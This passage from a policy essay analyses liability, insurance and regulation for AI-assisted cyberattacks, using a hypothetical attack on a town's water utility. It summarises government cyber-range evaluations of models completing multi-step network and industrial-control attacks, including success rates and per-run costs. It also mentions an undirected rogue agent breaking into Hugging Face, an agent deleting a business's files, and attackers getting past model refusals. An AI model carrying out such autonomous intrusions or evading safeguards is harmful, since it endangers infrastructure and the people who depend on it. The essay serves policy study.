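In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), who include people from AIUC, insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, set out a plan for the whole market. They think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.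 Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are also optimistic, because insurers have eventually covered other new kinds of liability and can deal with AI injuries separately from harder categories.

The plan leaves a large gap in protection for the town. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers "will always struggle to control or price" criminal misuse, and that insurance cannot replace law enforcement. An insurer can test how often an agent deletes the wrong file, but it cannot easily predict how many criminals will choose its customer's agent next year or how many towns they will attack with it.

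### Whether insurers' demands have reduced breaches

The evidence on this question is thin. Trout shows that insurers now demand better controls, but not that their customers suffer fewer breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence is also indirect, since it mainly concerns how insurers assess customers and set prices.

Comparing insured and uninsured companies would not show whether insurers' security requirements reduce breaches. Insurers turn away applicants with poor security, so their customers would suffer fewer breaches even if the requirements had no effect. Following similar companies before and after some of them had to adopt a particular control would be more useful. Insurers' profits are not good evidence either, since an insurer can stay profitable by raising premiums.

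The clearest cases of insurance improving safety come from other fields. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began a joint project that pooled claims to work out what was killing patients. Doctors who adopted the safer practices it recommended paid 15 to 25 per cent less in premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the project was not the only cause. Unlike the hazards of anaesthesia, attackers adapt to defeat safer practices.

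Companies may lose much of their existing insurance cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers have applied to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of these requests by April 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under a policy with that wording, the insurer of the town's deployer could refuse to pay once the residents' complaint alleged that the coding agent was used.

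Victims' own insurance may also leave losses uncovered. Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* explains that most cyber policies assume a human attacker, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face's policy covers a break-in by an agent that nobody directed. The town's utility would not have that problem, because a criminal directed the attack, but its policy might cover only part of the damage. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that insured businesses recover 28 per cent of their losses in the average breach. At that rate, the utility would recover $2.8 million for its $10 million of equipment.

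### Paying twice to insure the same injury

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price AI liability well. Mark Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that even if they could, strict liability would duplicate insurance that many injured people already have. Suppose a resident of the town has a $20,000 hospital bill, which is covered by the health insurance she pays for. If developers are strictly liable, their insurers must cover the same bill, and developers pass the cost on in their prices. The public then pays for two sets of insurance against the same injury.

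Strict liability would still be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm to justify the extra cost, but Geistfeld argues that supporters usually leave that cost out of the calculation. This is a good objection to strict liability for everyday injuries. It matters less for the town's businesses, because many of them would have no insurance against losing their water supply, and the law usually gives them no claim that would duplicate such insurance.

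Logue observes in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that health insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so users have no financial reason to avoid them. He would replace lawsuits over some physical injuries from AI with a federal scheme like workers' compensation, which pays fixed benefits regardless of fault.

### Rules that apply before an attack

Schwarcz and Wolff approve of how California changed course. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". Those included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

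Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Schwarcz and Wolff emphasise that the law caps penalties at $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The cap applies only to the state's fine for each breach and does not limit what victims can claim in court, so SB 53 adds to liability without replacing it.

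The law would do little about the attack on the town. The $50 million in losses is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, so the developer probably would not even have to report the criminal's misuse of its model.

New York's RAISE Act similarly gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois adopted a 72-hour rule in July 2026.

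The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the computing that brings a developer under SB 53. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines do not go to victims, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a companion law to help them sue over AI.

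Other proposals would have private bodies do the checking. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, under which large developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to examine their safety controls every six months. Developers that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

An Ohio bill would replace much of liability with the same kind of checking. If a licensed body had verified a system, courts would presume that its maker was not liable for the kinds of harm the body had examined. A victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the maker had committed intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier or hidden risks. If the town's developer had passed such a check for cyber misuse and then failed to follow up an alert about the attacker, the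 residents' strongest negligence claim would probably fail, because ignoring an alert is careless but seldom intentional.

Weil fears that developers will shop around for lenient verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they examined. Those rules would help, but the developer would still choose the verifier and pay its fees. CSIS's study received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea.

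Unlike a lawsuit, regulation applies before anyone is hurt and does not depend on finding the attacker. But regulators often know no more than insurers about which safeguards work, as Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge. Regulators can also back down, as the EPA did when states challenged its cybersecurity checks on water systems. The strongest part of Schwarcz and Wolff's case is therefore their narrowest proposal, that governments should require companies to report incidents. Congress did not pass a general reporting law for attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, two decades after California passed its law on stolen data. Trout also wants more disclosure, because insurers cannot price risks that companies hide.

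Regulation also does not remove the need for liability if insurance is to play a part. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) warn that insurance "likely will not work without liability". A developer that expects no claims has little reason to buy insurance against them, whatever safety conditions the policy includes.

### Attacks by foreign states

Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. A public service can therefore be left without cover for the attacks it most needs to insure against.

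The best-known dispute began in 2017 with NotPetya, destructive software that the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, which refused to pay, citing an exclusion for warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. The parties settled in January 2024, a day before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

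In 2022, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell specialist cover, told those insurers to exclude from their cyber policies any state-backed attack that significantly impairs a country's ability to function. They also had to set out how they would decide who was responsible for an attack.

The town's utility would probably still be covered under that kind of wording. The loss of one town's water would not impair a whole country, and an insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, which is difficult when nobody has identified the attacker. An exclusion for all attacks on critical infrastructure would leave the utility without cover.

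But if a foreign state did the same damage to 200 towns, the losses would reach $10 billion. Insurers would have a strong reason to invoke the exclusion and a much better argument that it applied.

### How governments handle nuclear accidents and terrorism

The United States has dealt before with losses too large for private insurers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to carry insurance, makes them share the cost of a major accident and caps what they owe. Compensation comes in stages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

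| Source of money | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Charges on all operators after the accident, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| A further 5 per cent charge, if needed | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at $15.5 billion before the extra 5 per cent. The act commits Congress only to consider whether victims need more than that, although CSIS, like Trout and colleagues, describes the government as covering losses above that amount.

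The scheme worked well for the first victims of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned what they did not spend. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action for economic losses. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

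Victims normally need a valid claim under state law to receive compensation under the act, although operators lose their main defences if the Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". It did not declare one for Three Mile Island.

Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Frontier developers would insure themselves for a first layer of losses, share the next through a jointly owned insurer and leave the rest to the government. According to CSIS, the first layer would be about $500 million. The town's $50 million would fall within it, so the jointly owned insurer would pay nothing. The victims would be sure of a defendant able to pay, but under a negligence rule they would still get nothing from a careful developer.

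Shared losses could still make developers safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance is most likely to reduce harm when it covers rare catastrophes in an industry with poor incentives. He would require the few largest developers to insure against such catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together, and would bar each from setting up its own insurer. Nuclear operators founded a joint inspection body after Three Mile Island because they knew that one company's accident could damage them all. Serious incidents have since fallen sharply.

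CSIS doubts that the nuclear approach would transfer easily to AI. The United States has about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, while thousands of businesses have built AI models into their products. The operator is also known after a reactor accident, but an attack on a water utility doesn't show which model the attacker used.

Terrorism insurance offers another model. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover and some construction projects stopped. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer the cover and repays them for part of very large losses. It can apply to a cyberattack, but it would not help the town, for three reasons:

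- The Treasury secretary must certify the attack as terrorism, which requires an aim of coercing the public or influencing the government. Nobody knows what the town's attacker wanted.
- Since the 2019 renewal, the government has paid only if the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million.
- The money goes to insurers, so people and businesses without terrorism cover get nothing.

The 200-town campaign might meet the first two conditions, but the third would still exclude many victims. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that the programme acts as a subsidy and so encourages risk-taking. Since 2018, Britain's equivalent, Pool Re, has covered physical damage from cyberterrorism, including, potentially, damage to pumps, but it too requires the attack to be terrorism.

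### A fund for the town

A fund designed for attacks on public services could avoid these conditions. It could, for example, pay soon after an attack, regardless of who was responsible, and cover all of the residents' losses, 80 per cent of the utility's and 60 per cent of the businesses'.

| Victim | Loss | Fund pays | Victim bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | $5 million | $5 million | Nothing |
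| Water utility | $10 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| Businesses | $35 million | $21 million | $14 million |
| Total | $50 million | $34 million | $16 million |

For the victims, this is far better than most lawsuits they could bring. Under the EU's product liability directive, for example, they could recover only the residents' $5 million.

But the fund would make the utility less careful. Without it, the utility bears its own loss and pays the residents, so at a 1-in-500 chance of the attack, the 20-day delay in patching has an expected cost of $30,000. That justifies spending $10,000 to disconnect the remote-access product in the meantime. With the fund, the utility's expected cost of waiting falls to $4,000, and it would leave the product connected.

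The fund could refuse to pay a utility that had left a known flaw exposed to the internet for more than a few days. The utility would then risk the full $10 million loss, an expected cost of $20,000, and would disconnect the product. But American water utilities have no such deadline now, so the fund would need a regulator to set one and check who had met it.

The fund would also need a way to keep software sellers, deployers and developers careful. After paying the victims, it could sue any company whose carelessness contributed to the attack, and it would have more expertise and patience for this than 4,000 households. But if it only took over the victims' own claims, the economic loss rule would probably prevent it from recovering the $21 million it had paid the businesses. Congress would have to give it a broader claim of its own.

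Ten such attacks a year would cost the fund $340 million. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether public money should support private technological risk when the public benefit is less clear than it is with vaccines. That is a good reason to charge software sellers and model developers instead of taxpayers. But a charge based only on revenue would repeat the mistake of cyber insurance, because a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

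Workers' compensation insurers deal with this problem by charging many employers more after accidents. The fund could similarly charge a developer more each time an attacker used the developer's model to damage a public service. To do that fairly, it would have to find out which model the attacker had used and how much difference the model had made.

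## How much a model adds to an attack, and whether a victim can prove it

A fund that charged developers for attacks and a court hearing the residents' lawsuit would both have to decide whether the attacker could have cut off the town's water without the model. The developer would argue that a determined criminal would have got in anyway or used a competitor's model. Government institutes and developers published many measurements of models' hacking ability in 2026. Most of them show how dangerous a new model is, but only some help a court decide what would have happened without it.

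### Tests on simulated office networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of test. In its narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. In its cyber ranges, the model starts with access to a simulated network and must carry out a whole attack step by step.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release for anyone to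 download. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in 10 attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with an average of step 28.5 for the best American models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Those are prices per attempt, and GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average, so a fair comparison with a human has to include the cost of failed runs. If one in ten $85 runs succeeds, each success costs $850 on average, compared with $3,000 for an expert who charges $150 an hour for 20 hours. That saving is useful to a criminal, but not having to find an expert willing to commit the crime may matter more.

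Models also save time. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's hardest tasks in 10 minutes 22 seconds, where a human expert might need 12 hours. That is a single task, and many of AISI's human times are estimates, because it timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured in expert hours, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above this trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt, so the narrow tasks are now too easy to measure how much further the strongest models can go.

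### What developers report about their own models

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, its first model to get that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test built on known flaws in browser software. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

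Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security firm ran with OpenAI's cooperation, on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI reports working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Human experts led OpenAI's assessments, which may explain some of the difference, and the two companies may also define "hardened" differently.

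In Irregular's tests, Astra barely improved on its predecessor at evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, scoring 52 per cent against 51. The gains came in finding and exploiting flaws, which an attacker needs to do against any victim, while evasion matters most against a victim who is monitoring for attacks.

Anthropic similarly described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released, at least matching Claude Mythos 5 across its internal tests. Developers usually compare a new model with their previous one. That is sensible for deciding which safeguards to add, but a court would need to compare what the town's attacker did with the model to what the same person could have done without it.

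### People with and without a model

A controlled study could supply that comparison. Researchers would recruit people with no hacking experience, give a randomly chosen half of them a model, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. None of the evaluations above did this. Their human figures come from experts, while the worry about cheap attacks is mostly about non-experts.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) came closer to measuring how much a model adds by following an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent system to attempt challenges from a national competition. But with only one participant, the study can't separate the system's contribution from the student's.

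Real campaigns also provide some evidence of how much a model adds. In the DeepSeek-assisted campaign that Piazza examined, the agent seems to have added little. Anthropic estimates that Claude did most of the work for a Chinese state-sponsored group, but that share is a poor measure of what the model added, because an attacker may be able to do the same work with simpler tools.

Surnow's *Who Pays?* reports that the time between the announcement of a flaw and a working attack on it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Because that period starts years before general-purpose models could write such attacks, the figures do not show how much of the drop is due to AI.

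### Industrial control systems

There is much less evidence for the systems that run pumps, valves and power lines. AISI tests models on these systems with a range called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that no model could finish it in an earlier round of testing. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

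The public evidence that a model can attack industrial systems on its own consists largely of three successes by one model in one simulation. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The Senate testimony about a model that guided attackers towards a water facility's control network is more realistic evidence, but it concerns a model helping people and does not show how far they would have got without it.

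The gap may matter less in the town's case than it seems. The utility's staff ran the pumps through an ordinary remote-access product, so an attacker who took over that product could do whatever the staff could do. Much of the skill needed for this is the same skill used to attack office networks. If the target were a power plant whose controls were behind several more layers of protection, the developer could argue more convincingly that its model could not have carried out the attack.

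### What the tests leave out

CAISI lists the main differences between The Last Ones and a real network. Nobody defends the range, the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and the designers built in a route to the end. The model also starts inside the network, so the range does not measure how an attacker gets in. These differences make the results look worse for victims than they would be in a well-defended company.

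Other testing choices make models look weaker than they are. On its narrow tasks, AISI limits how much text a model can process so that results stay comparable over the years, and it found that raising the limit helps recent models most. Its cyber ranges allow 40 times as much text, and AISI thinks performance would probably improve with an even higher limit.

CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do, but the town's attacker used a commercial product and had to get past whatever protections it had. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests that try to trick it, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lawsuit would concern the help the attacker obtained despite such safeguards.

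A small water utility with an unpatched product and nobody watching its systems at night resembles AISI's range more closely than a bank does. CAISI concluded that even Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone gives it access. The tests are therefore better evidence for the victims least able to protect themselves.

### Whether another model would have served as well

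A claimant in a negligence case must normally pass the but-for test by showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The jury applies this test to the careless act, not to the model as a whole. If the developer's staff ignored an alert about the town's attacker, the jury must decide what the attacker would have done if the staff had closed the account.

The standard of proof is more likely than not. Let *p* be the attacker's chance of success as things happened, and *q* the chance if the developer had taken care. Given that the attack succeeded, the probability that the carelessness made the difference is

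(*p* − *q*) / *p*

assuming that care by the developer could never have helped the attacker. The residents win on this point only if *q* is less than half of *p*. American courts have applied similar reasoning to drugs and toxic chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required evidence that a drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

How much a model adds to an attack depends on what the attacker would otherwise have used. By CAISI's figures, two closed models completed The Last Ones in 7 and 6 of 10 attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in 1. Suppose the town's attacker used the model that succeeded 7 times. That model added less if the attacker could otherwise have used the other closed model than if the only alternative was Kimi K3.

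| If the developer had closed the account, the attacker would have | Chance of success | Probability that the carelessness made the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Given up | 0% | 100% |
| Tried once with a model like Kimi K3 | 10% | 86% |
| Tried ten times with a model like Kimi K3 | 65% | About 35% if the attacker also had ten tries with the stronger model |
| Switched to the other strong model | 60% | 14% |

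The residents win in the first two rows and lose in the others. The third row assumes that each attempt is independent and that nobody notices the failures. Those assumptions hold on the range but often not on real networks. If a utility would have spotted the second or third failed attempt, its residents have a stronger case against the developer, because the attacker could not have made up for a weaker model by trying repeatedly.

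The defence will strengthen as capable models multiply. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Its advantage in finding flaws was much less clear, since earlier models could already do this well and a security start-up claims that even small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

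A developer's best argument about substitutes therefore concerns the search for flaws. The town's attacker did not need to search, because the flaw in the library was already public. The model may have contributed the attack itself, and the strongest models were furthest ahead at that task. Their lead helps the residents' case if the attack happened soon after such a model came out, and helps less the later the attack happened. A jury hearing the case three years later would need evidence of what other models could do on the day of the attack, and developers may have withdrawn those models by then.

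The law has a rule for cases where either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, someone who carelessly started one of them cannot escape liability by pointing to the other. The rule does not clearly cover a competitor's model that the attacker never opened, because both fires were actually burning, whereas what the attacker would have done with the other model is a guess.

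The residents' best answer may be that the competitor should have refused the attacker too. If every developer could excuse its carelessness by citing the others' carelessness, none would pay, even if together they could easily have prevented the attack. Judges therefore have a strong reason not to count a rival's likely negligence in a developer's favour. This argument does not help the residents when the attacker could instead have downloaded a model and run it alone.

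### The attacker's crime

Even if the model made the difference, the developer could argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause. Two American railroad cases show when courts have accepted and rejected that argument. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a derailed tank car spilled gasoline and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad would escape liability if he had meant to start a fire, but not if he had merely been careless. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train carried a young woman past her station and the conductor had her walk back through an area known for dangerous vagrants, where two men raped her. Virginia's highest court held that the railroad could be liable, because it had a duty to protect her from that danger.

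A developer that tested its model carefully before releasing it would cite the spilled gasoline case, while one that ignored an alert about an attacker looks more like the railroad in the second case.

A developer that has published a report rating its model "Critical" for hacking can hardly claim that a hacking crime was unforeseeable, though it might still argue that nobody could have predicted this attack on this town. Yao discusses a scholarly answer, that courts should consider whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable, not the particular instance. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care, but thinks it leaves the harder problem of dividing fault among the parties. The tests above can help both sides, because a victim can use them to show that the developer knew the danger, and the developer can use them to show that its rivals' models were nearly as dangerous.

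### When nobody learns that the attacker used a model

The town's residents know that the attacker used a coding agent, but many victims will know only that somebody broke in. A model leaves no signature that a victim can rely on. Even Hugging Face could not tell what kind of model had broken in until OpenAI came forward.

The best evidence is usually on the developer's or deployer's servers. A claimant can demand documents from a company it has sued, but American federal courts dismiss complaints that do not state facts making the claim plausible. The town therefore could not sue every AI company and hope to find the right one. By the time the police had traced the attacker's account, if they ever did, the developer might have deleted its records or the deadline for suing might have passed.

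Without a duty to keep records, tougher liability could fall hardest on the developers that behave best, which would create a bad incentive. Anthropic made itself easy to sue when it caught a state-sponsored group, stopped it and announced what had happened. A company that kept no logs and didn't look for misuse would probably never be named in a complaint.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes no-fault compensation, the "net", as a way to help victims without assigning blame. Only this approach would help a victim who never learns that a model was involved.

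### Logs, a shifted burden and market shares

Yao would require the developer or deployer that controls an agent's records to keep tamper-evident logs of what the user typed, which tools the agent used, what it had permission to do and who approved each step. If the logs were missing or incomplete, a court could assume that they would have hurt the company's case, or require the company to disprove the claim. Yao's proposal would mainly help victims prove what happened and who did it, while Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule makes carelessness easier to prove.

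In the town's case, investigators could match the times in the deployer's log with the times at which the pumps stopped. That works only if the utility keeps its own records, and a small one may not. Keeping every customer's conversations for years would also create a store of private information that attackers would like to steal, so a sensible rule would cover only sessions in which an agent connects to other people's systems. Such a rule wouldn't help against an attacker who runs a downloaded model, because the attacker controls the log.

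**Shifting the burden of proof** would go further. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not show whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court made each shooter prove that the pellet was not his. The EU's product liability directive is milder, making proof easier in technically complex cases.

Shifting the full burden of proof on causation in the town's favor would make the developer prove that the attack would have succeeded without its carelessness. The developer is well placed to try, because it could rebuild the utility's system, run the attack repeatedly with its own model and with the alternatives available at the time, and show the jury the success rates. But some evidence will be inconclusive, and the developer would then pay for some attacks that it did nothing to make possible. In Summers v. Tice,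 the court shifted the burden to two hunters who had both been careless, so a court should at least require proof of the developer's carelessness before doing the same here.

**Market-share liability** applies when victims cannot identify the maker of the product that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer or other illnesses because their mothers took the drug DES in pregnancy, often decades earlier. The women could not say which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each maker would pay according to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question.

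The drug was essentially the same whoever made it, but AI models differ in hacking ability and in how readily they refuse. Suppose three developers have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, and the smallest checks its customers so badly that it serves 70 per cent of the criminals. If the three together owed $1 million for an attack and split it by market share, the careless smallest company would pay $200,000 and the more careful largest one $500,000, and neither would gain anything by improving. There are also no reliable sales figures for downloaded copies. Market-share liability suits AI models even less than handguns, for which New York's highest court rejected it in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not interchangeable and their makers marketed them differently.

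### How mock jurors divide the blame

If a case reaches a jury, jurors will have to assign each party a percentage of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested how people do this when one candidate is an AI system, which the law does not allow them to blame. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories: a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an agent that deleted a business's files. None of the stories involved a cyberattack, and all concerned unintentional harm.

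In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault among the victim, the business that deployed the AI system, the user and the system itself. Next, the researchers told them that the system was not a legal person and had them divide the fault again without it. Finally, participants learned some rules for turning fault into money and repeated the exercise with a calculator that showed the financial result.

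About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story, and the researchers tracked where that blame went in the second phase. For the leaked manuscript, three participants had first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the system. One moved all of the system's 15 points to the deployer. Another spread them roughly in proportion among the other three, so each share rose. The third raised the victim to 25 and the user to 45, and cut the deployer to 30.

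In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system (73 per cent), some of its share went to the victim or the user, but that includes people who merely scaled up the remaining shares. When the researchers allowed for scaling, 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent) still moved extra blame to the victim or the user. The lower figure is the better sign of a real shift away from the company. Using the higher figure that way assumes that a deployer should absorb all of its system's blame, as an employer does for an employee, a view Nguyen and colleagues do not fully commit to.

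The last phase tested rules under which one percentage point of blame can change who pays everything. Some participants learned about a rule of this kind, such as joint and several liability or a rule that gives victims nothing if they are half to blame. Critics of such rules expect jurors to adjust the percentages to get the result they want, but few participants did. Among answers given under one of these rules, 10 of 258 crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had not learned one. None of the four rules had a clear effect alone, though the pooled results showed a small shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour.

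The people who crossed the threshold for making the deployer pay the whole award rarely admitted why. One raised the deployer's fault from 10 per cent to 51, exactly the threshold, and explained this by assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though nothing in the story suggested such a promise.

The study is only a rough guide to the town's case, because participants answered alone, without lawyers or deliberation, and no story had a developer separate from the deployer. The user who attacked the town is a criminal whom nobody can find, so the residents cannot collect money for any blame that shifts from the agent to the user.

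In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put most responsibility for dealing with AI risks on the developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Their answers concern who should reduce future risks, however, while a jury decides who was at fault for one event.

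### Who pays the attacker's share

Suppose a jury puts 60 per cent of the blame on the attacker, 10 per cent on the developer, 5 per cent on the deployer, 15 per cent on the software seller and 10 per cent on the utility. The residents, who did nothing wrong, are owed $5 million.

| | Share of fault | Each pays only its share | Attacker's share spread among the rest | The same, if the utility is immune |
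| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | 60% | Nothing, though it owes $3 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer | 10% | $500,000 | $1.25 million | $1.67 million |
| Deployer | 5% | $250,000 | $625,000 | $833,000 |
| Software seller | 15% | $750,000 | $1.875 million | $2.5 million |
| Utility | 10% | $500,000 | $1.25 million | Nothing |
| **Residents collect** | | **$2 million** | **$5 million** | **$5 million** |

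If each party pays only its own share, the residents lose the attacker's $3 million, and each percentage point of fault that a juror moves from the developer to the attacker costs them another $50,000. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $5 million, even from the developer alone. The third column shows what each party finally pays if all four can pay and the law divides the attacker's share in proportion to fault, as American law usually does with a share that nobody can collect. Each pays two and a half times its own share. If the deployer went bankrupt or state law protected the utility, the others would pay more.

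Making a developer with 10 per cent of the fault pay $5 million is harsh, but leaving the residents with $3 million of losses is harsher, because they were not at fault and could not protect themselves. The developer can at least pursue the other companies and insure against some of the risk.

Many states have adopted a compromise under which only a defendant with more than half of the fault can owe the whole award. This would not help the town's residents, because the attacker's 60 per cent share leaves no one else with more than 40 per cent. In cases of deliberate crime, such a rule usually protects every defendant who can pay from owing the whole award.

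Some courts divide fault differently when the harm comes from a crime. Under the *Restatement*'s rules, a defendant whose fault was failing to protect the victim from a particular crime must also cover the criminal's share. Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), when it refused to let the businesses responsible for a store's car park reduce their liability by blaming the gunman who shot a customer there. The rule would fit a developer that ignored an alert about the attacker, but it would fit less well if the developer's only fault was failing to warn the deployer about the model's abilities.

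Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for harm caused by two or more parties who carelessly deployed or used generative AI. They point out that Nevada and Oregon keep joint liability for some kinds of pollution, although in negligence cases both states generally make each defendant pay only its own share. Their proposal, as worded, would not cover the attack on the town, because the attacker acted deliberately and neither the seller nor the utility was careless with an AI system. A legislature that wanted to help the residents would have to extend the proposal to crimes that the careless parties should have prevented.

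Because the utility was 10 per cent at fault, it could not recover the full $10 million for its own equipment. In most states it would be entitled to $9 million. It would collect $3 million of that if the developer, deployer and seller each paid only their own shares, and up to $9 million if they were jointly liable and the utility's licence did not cap what the seller owed. In the few states that still bar any claimant who was even slightly careless, it would get nothing.

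## Effects on the capacity to defend

The town's utility, the company that sold its remote-access product, and the maintainer of the library inside that product could each have asked an AI model to look for weaknesses in it before the attacker did. Their requests would have looked much like the attacker's, so a developer that feared being held liable for the attack might have refused them all.

### Why defenders need the same abilities

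Repairing a flaw requires finding it, showing that it matters and writing a fix. The second step looks most like a crime because the usual proof is a working attack. The fix for PHP2Shell stalled while nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, and PHP's developers released it ten weeks after they learned that an attacker could do so. That evidence probably restarted work on the fix, and a model that never helps anyone demonstrate an attack would not have helped produce it.

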